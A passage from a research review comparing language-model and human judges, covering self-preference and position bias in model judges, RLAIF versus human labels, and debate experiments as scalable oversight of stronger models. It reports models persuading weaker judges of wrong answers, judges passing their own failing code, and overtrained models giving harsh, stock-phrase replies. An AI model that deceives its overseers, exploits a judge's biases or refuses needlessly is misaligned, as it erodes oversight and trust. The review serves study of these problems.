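The human figures come from 20 graduate students and 50 questions, with a different person judging each order. They therefore include disagreement between people, while the models' figures measure each model's inconsistency with itself. Even so, people also found the close comparisons much harder.

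The hard version resembles reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, where a judge chooses among answers from one model. A judge that reliably ranks different chatbots may therefore be much less useful for producing training labels. Feng and colleagues reduced the inconsistency by 16% by having each judge write its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair.

Taking several votes from the same model can add little accuracy. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked small Qwen3 models to judge the same deliberately tricky comparisons several times. Their errors were almost perfectly correlated from one vote to the next, and for the smallest model, a majority of five votes was right 48.2% of the time, against 46.3% for a single vote. Larger and newer judges were more accurate and less sensitive to the order of the answers, but a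 recent MiniMax model still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when that order was reversed.

### Judges that favor themselves and their relatives

Self-preference may explain the largest mismatch in AlpacaFarm's ranking. Simulated annotators put ChatGPT 15 points ahead of PPO, while people put it two points behind. Dubois and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT did badly with people because they had told it to keep its answers short, but the simulated annotators favored long answers just as much, so length doesn't easily explain the disagreement. Nine of the 13 simulated annotators were versions of GPT-4 or ChatGPT, and both of those systems scored about nine points higher with simulated annotators than with people. However, the PPO models in the two runs had also learned from different labels, which confounds the comparison.

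This mismatch is an error in the simulation, because the test treats people's judgments as the standard. The researchers call it minor because they didn't expect a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to be much better than ChatGPT. That expectation may be reasonable.

Clear criteria don't eliminate models' preference for their own output. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models whether programs passed specific tests, then ran the tests to check their answers. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark failing code as passing when the code was its own as when it came from unrelated models, although it rarely made mistakes of any kind. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, GPT-5 overrated itself by more than four points out of 100 relative to a panel of judges. The Llama models showed no such bias there.

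Some of a model judge's apparent preference for its own answers is poor judgment, because a model that gets a question wrong may also be unable to recognize a wrong answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured in earlier experiments.

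On AlpacaEval questions, Qwen 2.5 32B voted for its own inferior answers 22.3% of the time, 11.9 percentage points more often than it voted for another model's inferior answers. The smallest Qwen models showed no such excess. A panel of other models decided which answers were inferior, so shared errors could have affected these figures.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding the names of the systems removed only about 8% of the bias in medical comparisons. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models score selections instead of written text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made the selections. It returned when the researchers labeled a selection as the judge's own, even if the label was false. Judges probably favor familiar writing as well as their own names, and hiding the names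 addresses only the preference for names.

A language model used as a judge can favor models trained on its own writing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained copies of the same small models on answers by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then used those three models as judges. GPT-4o and Gemini each favored the copy trained on its own answers. For copies of Qwen 2.5 14B tested on a set of difficult questions, each judge's win rate for its own student was on average 37% higher than the mean of the two judges' win rates for that student. The effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama. A company that uses one model both to write training data and to judge the results could mistake imitation of the judge for improvement.

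### Human ceilings in recent audits

Whether a language-model judge is as good as a person depends on the task. In Yang and colleagues' audit, the best judge reached a κ of 0.75 on general instructions, well below the human ceiling of 0.92. On technical questions, the best judge's 0.62 was slightly above the human figure of 0.56. The judge in *EUDAIMONIA*, which nearly reached its ceiling, only had to decide whether an answer violated a given rule.

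A model judge is hard to evaluate when the human scorers disagree with each other. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three people and three models score analyses of human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the models agreed with each other much more than the people did (α of 0.41 against 0.09), but their scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average human score. The paper concludes that the models' scores were consistent with a pattern the models shared, not with human judgment. That may be true, but if 0.09 is the reliability of one person's score, even a perfect judge's scores would correlate at only about 0.48 with the average of three people's scores.

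Human raters who agree with each other may still be unsuitable for ranking systems. Narayanan's crowdworkers agreed well about news summaries, but their ratings contained no detectable information about which system had written a summary. In Narayanan's tests, making the judge 64 times larger raised its correlation with experts from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.06. Researchers should therefore check that their human raters can distinguish the systems before using them to validate a judge for ranking.

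### Which rankings to trust

Model judges work best for finding large differences between methods, especially when the models being compared share a starting point and the judge is unrelated to any of them. AlpacaFarm's four preference-trained models shared a starting point, and people ranked them in the same order as the simulated annotators did. A developer could reasonably use such a simulation to discard weak methods and reserve human judgments for the rest.

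Human annotators are needed to rank methods whose scores are close. With simulated annotators, PPO beat best-of-1,024 by only 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error. GPT-5's bias toward its own medical answers was more than twice that gap, and collecting more verdicts wouldn't remove the bias.

New styles of output also need human judges, because a bias correction works only for features that someone has thought to measure. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators matched human preferences about length on the answers available in 2023, but the same preference became a problem once developers could gain from exploiting it. When a judge model is related to one of the models being compared, an unrelated judge is a useful check, but Pombal and colleagues found that even a panel from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it.

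## Training on AI feedback and letting people judge the result

AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators helped researchers choose a method, and people could still label the data for the final model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model judge labels that data too, and people rate only the finished system. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) found in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that people chose summaries from a system trained on AI labels as often as those from one trained on human labels. But two systems can earn equal ratings after learning different things. Some of the gains credited to AI feedback may also come from weak starting models.

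### How a model produces a label

Lee and colleagues labeled pairs of answers with PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. Their prompt contained instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, and then a text with two candidate answers, and it ended with "Preferred Response=". They took the probabilities the model assigned to "1" and "2" as the next word and rescaled them to add up to one. This gave a soft label, such as 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second, which preserved the strength of the preference.

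To train a reward model on that label, they minimize

loss = −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p),

where p is the Bradley-Terry probability that the first answer wins. The loss is lowest at p = 0.6, which corresponds to a score difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A hard label of 1 would keep pushing the two scores apart without limit.

When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, PaLM 2 Large favored the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest PaLM 2 did so in 56%. They therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. For example, if an answer scores 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, its label is 0.6.

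With the simplest prompt, the model's labels for summaries matched human labels 76.1% of the time. Detailed instructions, plus a request to explain the choice before making it, raised this to 78.0%. Some other plausible improvements lowered agreement. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions cut it to 69.8%, and averaging over 16 randomly sampled explanations cut it to as little as 72.8%. Lee and colleagues compare their 78.0% with the 73% to 77% of the time that people agree with each other. This comparison probably makes the model look better than it is, because they tested it only on pairs where the human labeler had been very confident.

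In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 principles about harm and put one, drawn at random, in the prompt for each comparison. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Using many principles made the reward model more robust than using the same one every time.

Bai and colleagues also found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones. When the model reasoned in writing first, however, it usually committed to one answer, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%, which stopped the trained system from giving extreme responses. With that limit, the largest score difference a label can set as a target is about 0.41.

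### Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI was the first large demonstration of RLAIF, but it replaced only some of the human labels. Anthropic's researchers started with a model they had trained on human feedback to be helpful, with no training against harm. They gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, then had it criticize and rewrite its answers according to a set of principles. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

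The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of answers to the same kind of prompt, and a language model picked the less harmful answer in each pair. The reward model learned from 182,831 of these AI labels on harmlessness and 135,296 human labels on helpfulness. People also wrote the principles and about 42,000 of the harmful prompts.

Crowdworkers conversed with the models and chose between two models' replies at every turn, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. At a given level of helpfulness, they judged the models trained with AI labels less harmful than those trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

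This result doesn't show that AI labels are better than human ones, because the instructions to crowdworkers changed between the collection of the human training labels and the final test. The crowdworkers who supplied the earlier labels had picked whichever answer was more harmless, which probably rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the final test, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer an answer that engaged with the question if both were equally harmless. Human labels collected under the new instructions might have closed the gap.

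The experiment does show a practical advantage of AI labels. Developers can rewrite a principle and relabel everything without hiring anyone. They needed to do this when overtrained models became too harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. Lambert describes how developers have since extended AI feedback from choosing between answers to scoring them against written rubrics.

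### Human and AI labels on the same pairs

Lee and colleagues ran a much cleaner comparison. They used PaLM 2 Large to relabel the pairs in existing datasets of human preferences, and trained one reward model on each set of labels. They then used each reward model to train a copy of the smallest PaLM 2. The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies.

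For the first two tasks, people ranked answers from the different systems without knowing which system wrote each one. The baseline is the model before reinforcement learning. The last column of the table shows a separate test in which people marked each reply as harmless or harmful.

| System | Summaries: wins against baseline | Helpful replies: wins against baseline | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
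| Baseline | n/a | n/a | 64% |
| Human labels | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| AI labels | 71% | 63% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, the system trained on AI labels beat the one trained on human labels 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful replies. Both systems wrote longer summaries than the baseline, at just over 160 characters against 132. Correcting for length reduced their win rates against the baseline to 59% (AI labels) and 61% (human labels). Length therefore explained part of their improvement over the baseline, but the two systems still performed similarly after the correction.

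The study was large enough to rule out a big difference, but perhaps not a small one. Three raters judged each of about 2,000 sets of answers across all the experiments. A comparison based on 500 sets would have a margin of error of up to four percentage points.

The 12-point lead on harmlessness is statistically significant, but Lee and colleagues' raters judged these replies only for harm, so the test can't show whether the safer system was also less useful. This matters because, as Bai and colleagues point out, an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless and useless.

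The researchers estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67. The first figure uses GPT-4's prices in 2023 and covers labeling each pair of answers twice, once in each order. The second assumes a commercial rate of $0.11 per 50 words. Neither includes the cost of training annotators or setting up the system.

Even poor labels produced good results. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, yet a system of the same size trained on its labels beat the baseline 68% of the time. The researchers also tried skipping the reward model and having the small model score each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. This system won 74% of comparisons with the baseline on summaries and 66% on helpful replies. For the helpful replies, the system began training as an exact copy of the model that scored it.

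### Equal ratings, different systems

A win rate of 50% may mean that the two systems always produce answers of similar quality, or that each is clearly better on half of the prompts. A developer would want to know which, especially if one system's failures are more dangerous.

The reward models in Lee and colleagues' study had certainly learned different things. The researchers tested them on human preferences that they had held back from training:

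| Task | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Helpful replies | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Harmless replies | 72.1% | 69.7% |

The reward models trained on human labels had an advantage, because the test labels came from the same source as their training labels. Even so, an eight-point gap on helpful replies made no detectable difference to how people rated the trained systems.

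Lee and colleagues also read the summaries themselves. The system trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as an author's age, where the system trained on AI labels did not. The second system sometimes wrote run-on sentences or ended with a question that wasn't in the post. These patterns may not hold generally, because when people ranked 70 pairs of summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the differences were not statistically significant.

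One of the paper's examples shows how a tie can arise. A teenager had bought a used computer for 5,000 kronor and a monitor for about 2,000, and his mother wanted him to return the computer. The summary from the system trained on human labels gave both prices correctly. The other summary gave the computer's price as 7,000 kronor, but it also mentioned that he had paid for part of the purchase with a card he shared with his family. A reader could reasonably choose either summary, and that choice would not show the mistake about the price.

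### A strong judge and a weak teacher

A comparison also depends on how good its baseline is. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed that many open models were trained first on answers written by GPT-3.5 and then on preferences from GPT-4, a stronger model. Any improvement in the second step could come from the preference training or simply from using GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5.

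Sharma and colleagues compared two ways of training models on the same set of prompts. Some models learned from GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and from GPT-4's preferences on the rest. Others learned to imitate GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. AI feedback usually improved on imitation of GPT-3.5 by more than ten percentage points. But imitating GPT-4 worked at least as well for every base model they tried, and further training on GPT-4's preferences then added little or no improvement. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

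Preference training has a disadvantage here because it mostly teaches a model to choose among answers it can already produce. In a toy simulation with 100 possible answers, the teacher's answers centered on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Preference training improved the student, but imitating the teacher improved it more, because the student's own attempts included almost nothing as good as the teacher's typical answer.

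No people judged these models. The same model supplied the preferences and compared the finished systems. This should have favored training on AI feedback, so its failure to do better is fairly convincing. People might have rated the systems differently, for example if the models trained to imitate GPT-4 had copied its style better than its accuracy.

The criticism affects only part of Lee and colleagues' result. Their summarization baseline was trained on summaries by Reddit users, and a model trained to imitate PaLM 2 Large's summaries might have beaten it just as easily. But the tie between the systems trained with human and AI labels doesn't depend on the baseline, because both were tested under the same conditions. And the small model that improved by scoring its own helpful replies had no stronger model to learn from, so a gap in ability between models can't be the only source of gains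 from AI feedback.

Sharma and colleagues also warn against applying their conclusion to human feedback. People find it easier to compare answers than to write excellent ones, so their preferences can teach a model more than their examples do. Having a language model compare two answers can cost more than having it write one, because it has to read both.

### Does agreement with people predict the result?

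Developers would like to choose a labeler without training a system on each candidate's labels. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is possible, using nine reward models and one chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B. The chatbot wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model picked the best answer and a lower-ranked one for contrast. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate copy of the chatbot on each reward model's pairs. They put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes in six days.

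The table compares each copy's rating with two measures of the reward model that trained it, both based on earlier Arena votes on difficult prompts. Agreement is the share of individual votes that the reward model predicted correctly. Rank correlation measures how well the reward model ordered 20 existing chatbots.

| Reward model | Agreement | Rank correlation | Arena rating after training |
|---|---|---|---|
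| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The untrained chatbot was rated 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. The best one added 38 points, which means users would choose the trained version over the original about 55% of the time.

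Agreement on individual pairs best predicted the final rating. In the table's figures, it has a correlation of 0.71 with the Arena rating, while the ranking measure's correlation is about zero. Skywork Gemma ordered existing chatbots better than any other reward model here, but its labels were no use for training. Training depends on comparing answers from the same model, and Feng and colleagues' judges were much less consistent on those comparisons. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, which describes the resulting benchmark, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest judging a labeler by agreement if the aim is training and by rank correlation if it is to compare models.

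A reward model's score in its worst category of prompts predicted the final ratings better than its average score did, perhaps because a system in training can exploit any weak area. Tests of whether the reward model preferred objectively correct answers also predicted the ratings, though less well than agreement with human votes did. Mathematics was the most predictive single subject in these tests. Scores on RewardBench, an older and widely used benchmark, correlated negatively with the final ratings.

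The best combination of measures reached a correlation of 0.80. With only nine reward models, even a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also picked the best predictors from a long list after seeing the results, and they used only one chatbot and one training algorithm.

Lee and colleagues trained two summarizers on labels from two different prompts. The reward model based on the simpler prompt predicted human preferences more accurately (77.9% against 74.2%), yet people preferred the summarizer trained with the other prompt 59% of the time. Agreement with human preferences is useful for rejecting bad labelers, but a difference of a few points isn't enough to choose between two decent ones.

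### Which pairs to send to people

Mixing human and AI labels doesn't always help. Lee and colleagues trained a summarizer on both, and people liked its summaries no better than those from a summarizer trained on human labels alone. A more promising approach is to have people label only the examples where the AI labels are likely to be wrong.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to find pairs that an AI has probably mislabeled. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. Where the reward model disagrees most strongly with a label it was trained on, the researchers flip the label automatically. They send the pairs with the next-strongest disagreement to people to label. A new reward model then trains on the human labels, repeated several times to give them more weight, and on the AI labels that the old reward model most clearly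 supported. The cycle then starts again.

The table shows how often systems trained on different labels beat a common baseline. People labeled 6% of the dialogue pairs and 7% of the summary pairs in the two mixed conditions.

| Labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, with randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
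| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

In Xu and colleagues' study, AI labels nearly matched human ones on summaries, as Lee and colleagues had also found, but produced no improvement on dialogue. The studies may disagree on dialogue because they used different labelers and training algorithms, or because Xu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge the finished systems. The lack of human judges also weakens the claim that targeted labels are better than a full set of human ones.

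This method is better at finding noise than bias. An isolated mistake stands out because the reward model has learned the opposite pattern from other pairs. If GPT-4o makes the same mistake consistently, the reward model learns it and agrees with the wrong labels, so people check almost none of them. Xu and colleagues ask people to check a sample of the pairs with the strongest agreement, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data and would reveal only a large mismatch.

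Disagreement between model judges may also help identify which AI labels people should check. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, four people reviewed 100 pairs of corrections. When they reached a consensus, the AI label matched it 77.4% of the time if three model judges had been unanimous and 57.9% of the time if the judges had split two to one. People also agreed with each other less on the split pairs, so a single human label may not be reliable enough to correct the AI label.

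### Other languages, cultures and expert fields

Summaries of English Reddit posts are a favorable test for AI labels because language models have been trained on a lot of similar text. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) studied a harder case, questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Native speakers rated answers from nine language models for cultural appropriateness, and the researchers trained smaller models to prefer the highest-rated answer to each question over the lowest-rated one. Gemma 2 9B's average score rose from 6.49 to 6.89 out of 10 on Chinese questions and from 5.33 to 5.84 on Arabic ones, but weaker models sometimes barely improved.

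The native speakers' preferences worked better than general-purpose preference datasets 3 to 17 times as large, including translated datasets with synthetic preferences. That is a good reason to collect local data, but it doesn't show that the labels had to come from people, because the general datasets covered different questions and their ratings were based on truthfulness and helpfulness instead of cultural fit. A direct test would have a language model rate the same answers the native speakers rated.

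*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compares two sets of labels for the same dataset of English dialogues by having people judge the systems trained on them. One set is the 50,000 original human labels, and the other comes from a probe, a simple classifier that uses a language model's internal activations. People preferred the system trained on the probe's labels when the training algorithm was IPO, but the one trained on the original labels when it was DPO. Four annotators judged 250 pairs across six comparisons, or roughly 42 pairs per comparison, so either result could be due to chance.

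Similar comparisons in expert fields are hard to find. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment, where a biased labeler could do serious harm. Their experiments don't show how much worse AI labels would be in these fields, because none of the three tasks required expert knowledge.

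## Debate and answer-checking experiments judged by models and by people

People who have read a Reddit post can easily judge a summary of it, but checking an answer about a book they haven't read or a field they don't know is much harder. AI systems increasingly answer questions of the harder kind, so researchers have tested whether a judge who knows less than the models can reach the right answer by watching them debate. The judge would ultimately be a person, but many experiments use a weaker language model instead. Results from human and model judges mostly agree that a debate is more useful than hearing one side, but they differ on how much more useful it is and on whether it helps at all when nothing is hidden from the judge.

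### Debate, consultancy and the information gap

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge reads the arguments and picks a winner. The idea depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. If they are, the honest side should usually win, and rewarding models for winning should make them more honest.

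Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. The consultant is assigned the correct answer half of the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues designed consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, where a model may defend a wrong answer with nobody to contradict it. Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because real assistants are right more than half of the time. A harder test is whether judges are more accurate with debate than without any help.

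The judge also has to know less than the debaters. Most studies create this information gap with QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. The debaters have the story and the judge doesn't. Debaters can quote short passages, and software marks the genuine quotations so that the judge can trust them. Researchers can also measure how well judges do with the whole story in front of them, which shows how much there was to gain. The share of that possible gain that a method achieves is called the performance gap recovered:

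PGR = (accuracy with help − accuracy alone) / (accuracy with the story − accuracy alone).

A judge who scores 50% alone, 80% after a debate and 90% with the story has recovered 75% of the gap.

### When human judges benefit

In the first tests with people, debate did not help. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds to answer each question while scanning the story. Short extracts chosen by a human writer improved their accuracy, but adding a written argument for each answer did not improve it further. The two arguments didn't respond to each other, so the researchers added rebuttals in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They tested 32 judges, kept the best 16 and allowed up to five minutes per judgment.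 These judges were right 74.8% of the time with extracts alone and 72.2% when they also saw arguments and rebuttals. The difference was not statistically significant.

Judges in both studies could search the story themselves, so they had almost as much information as the debaters and had to divide their time between the story and the arguments. Michael and colleagues did not give judges the story, and their judges were right more often in debates (84%) than in consultancies (74%). The 19 participants, most of them university debaters, took turns debating and judging. Access to the story may not fully explain the different result, because these debaters also answered the judge's questions and continued until the judge was ready to decide.

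When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Human judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 13% of the time. GPT-4 also quoted much less of the story than human debaters and consultants did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition. Using a model that argues and lies poorly can therefore make debate look useless, even with good judges, and make consultancy look safe. Stronger models may change both results.

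Michael and colleagues also recorded how confident the judges were. They ranked them by

score = log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50% immediately scores −1. Giving the right answer 80% after three extra rounds scores about −0.47, but giving it only 5% scores below −4. The average was −0.89 in human debates and below −1 in the other three conditions, even though judges picked the right answer in at least 74% of sessions. By this measure, the average judge in those three conditions would have done better to declare ignorance at the start. The penalty for extra rounds isn't the only reason, because without it the average for human consultancies would still be below −1. Judges were sometimes very confident in a wrong answer, which is a problem for any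 developer who wants to train on their confidence.

### The same debates, judged by people and by models

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct comparison of human and model judges. GPT-4-Turbo argued both sides, and a program chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts at each turn. In the main test, 21 people made 953 judgments on 47 questions about stories they could not read, and language models judged debates and consultancies on the same kind of question.

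People were right 60% of the time alone, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. The figures for model judges were 48%, 54% and 76%. Both kinds of judge therefore put the methods in the same order, and debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points in both cases. But consultancy helped people by 18 points and models by only six. With model judges, debate's advantage over consultancy was 22 points, more than twice the ten points found with people. (The gains over judging alone are approximate for people, because that figure came from a separate set of questions.)

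Model judges seem to have been too trusting. They sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to. Their accuracy in consultancies rose with more rounds of questions, and Khan and colleagues think the extra rounds made them less deferential. By contrast, in 74% of the consultancies that people got wrong, they had failed to extract the key evidence from a consultant who was hiding it.

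Debate closed about 60% of the gap in accuracy between model judges that couldn't read the stories and those that could. The figure for human judges is less certain because Khan and colleagues didn't test people who could read the stories. Based on earlier tests, they expected such readers to score at least 89%. Debate would have closed 97% of the gap if readers scored 89%, and 70% if they scored 100%.

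Khan and colleagues also used model judges to rate how persuasive each debater was. The judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending correct answers than wrong ones. More persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate. This is encouraging for debate as a training method, since a developer can reward persuasiveness without knowing the right answers.

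The researchers checked part of this result with people. As expected, human accuracy was lower with two less persuasive debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than with GPT-4-Turbo. But it was almost the same with Claude 2.1 as with GPT-3.5, although the model judges had rated Claude 2.1 139 Elo points higher, which corresponds to winning about 69% of debates between the two. GPT-4-Turbo was rated only 62 points above Claude 2.1, yet people were noticeably more accurate with it. The model judges' ratings matched the general direction of the effect but poorly predicted how much each debater would help people.

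### Debates with nothing hidden

Hiding a story from the judge simulates only an advantage in information. Future systems may also reason better than their judges, and a debater can't always prove a chain of reasoning with a quotation. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with 128 questions per task. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four language models of varying strength judged.

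Debate beat consultancy across the tasks. Most judges also did better with debate than when judging alone if the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. But debate helped little when everyone had the same information. On text tasks of this kind, it slightly helped GPT-3.5 and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. It hurt Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

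No people took part in this study, and the paper gives a good reason why they might do better. Developers train language models mainly to answer questions directly, so judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task for them. If so, the weak results reflect the judges' training more than any fault in debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy is also less impressive than it sounds, because using model judges had exaggerated the same advantage in Khan and colleagues' study.

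Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. On text tasks with no hidden article, it chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would also score 84%. The judges were just as easily convinced when the consultant had chosen wrongly. In the equivalent version of debate, they caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. This difference may not show up in average accuracy, but it matters for training because a judge who approves the model's mistakes will reinforce them.

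*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) addresses training more directly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal asked whether debate gives a weaker model judge better reward labels than consultancy or the bare answer. Debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, according to a review of the field in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

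Carro and colleagues ran their own experiment with human judges, this time without a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, and had Claude Opus 4.5 debate them. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after. In consultancies it changed from 51.3% to 48.8%. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% and the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

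The contrast in the paper's title is stronger than these results justify. The large models could probably answer most of the questions correctly without a debate, so a debate could raise their accuracy only a little and might lower it. The people started below chance, which was 50%, so guessing at random after the debate would have produced about half of the reported gain. Final accuracy was nine points higher with debate than with consultancy, but with roughly 100 people per condition, the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points. People may well benefit from debates of this kind, but showing it would take a larger study.

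### Judges with strong beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge factual claims about COVID-19. People have strong opinions on this subject, whereas the judges of the science fiction stories had no reason to care which answer was right. Half of the 68 held mainstream views about the disease and half held skeptical ones. GPT-4o supplied the arguments, with references. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

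Debate beat consultancy by 15 points among judges with mainstream views and by about five points among skeptics, where the advantage was not significant. Much of the difference between the two groups arose because consultants more often talked mainstream judges out of correct answers. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct initial answer, 39.5% of mainstream judges kept it, compared with 60.9% of skeptics.

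Rahman and colleagues then gave GPT-4o personas matching the participants' demographics and beliefs about COVID-19, and had it judge the same claims. The personas were right after 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for the people they were based on and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. The researchers see this as a sign that judges with personas could help supervise advanced AI.

The personas were much less successful at imitating people. After debates they gave the same verdict as the human judge 66.1% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o without a persona (67.9%). A person who is right 70.1% of the time and a model that is right 78.5% of the time would agree on about 61% of claims even if their mistakes were unrelated (0.701 × 0.785 + 0.299 × 0.215). In debates, then, the persona made the judge more accurate but not noticeably more like the person. In consultancies, though,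 personas raised agreement with people from 52.2% to 64.7%.

Carro and colleagues also instructed model judges to hold false beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 13% of questions correctly before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. Whether a simulated believer can be persuaded evidently depends on which model is used. Unlike a person's beliefs, the judges' beliefs came from instructions, which told them both to answer from the assigned point of view and to abandon it if the arguments were strong enough. Some of the differences between the models may come from how each resolved that conflict.

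The table shows the main results as the percentage of correct judgments. For the last two studies, "alone" means the judge's answer just before the debate.

| Study | Judges | Task and sample | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | Stories with timed access, 16 judges | 74.8 | n/a | 72.2 |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | Hidden stories, 250 sessions | n/a | 74 | 84 |
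| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | People | Hidden stories, 163 sessions | n/a | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | People | Hidden stories, 953 judgments | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | Hidden stories | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| Kenton and colleagues | Models | Nine tasks, 128 questions each | varies by task | below debate | above consultancy |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | COVID-19 claims, 896 sessions | 63.2 | 60.0 | 70.1 |
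| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o with personas | The same claims | n/a | n/a | 78.5 |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Science and technology, 507 people in five conditions | 41.3 | 48.8 | 57.6 |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | The same statements | 85.3 | 76.6 | 78.9 |

### Which differences between judges matter

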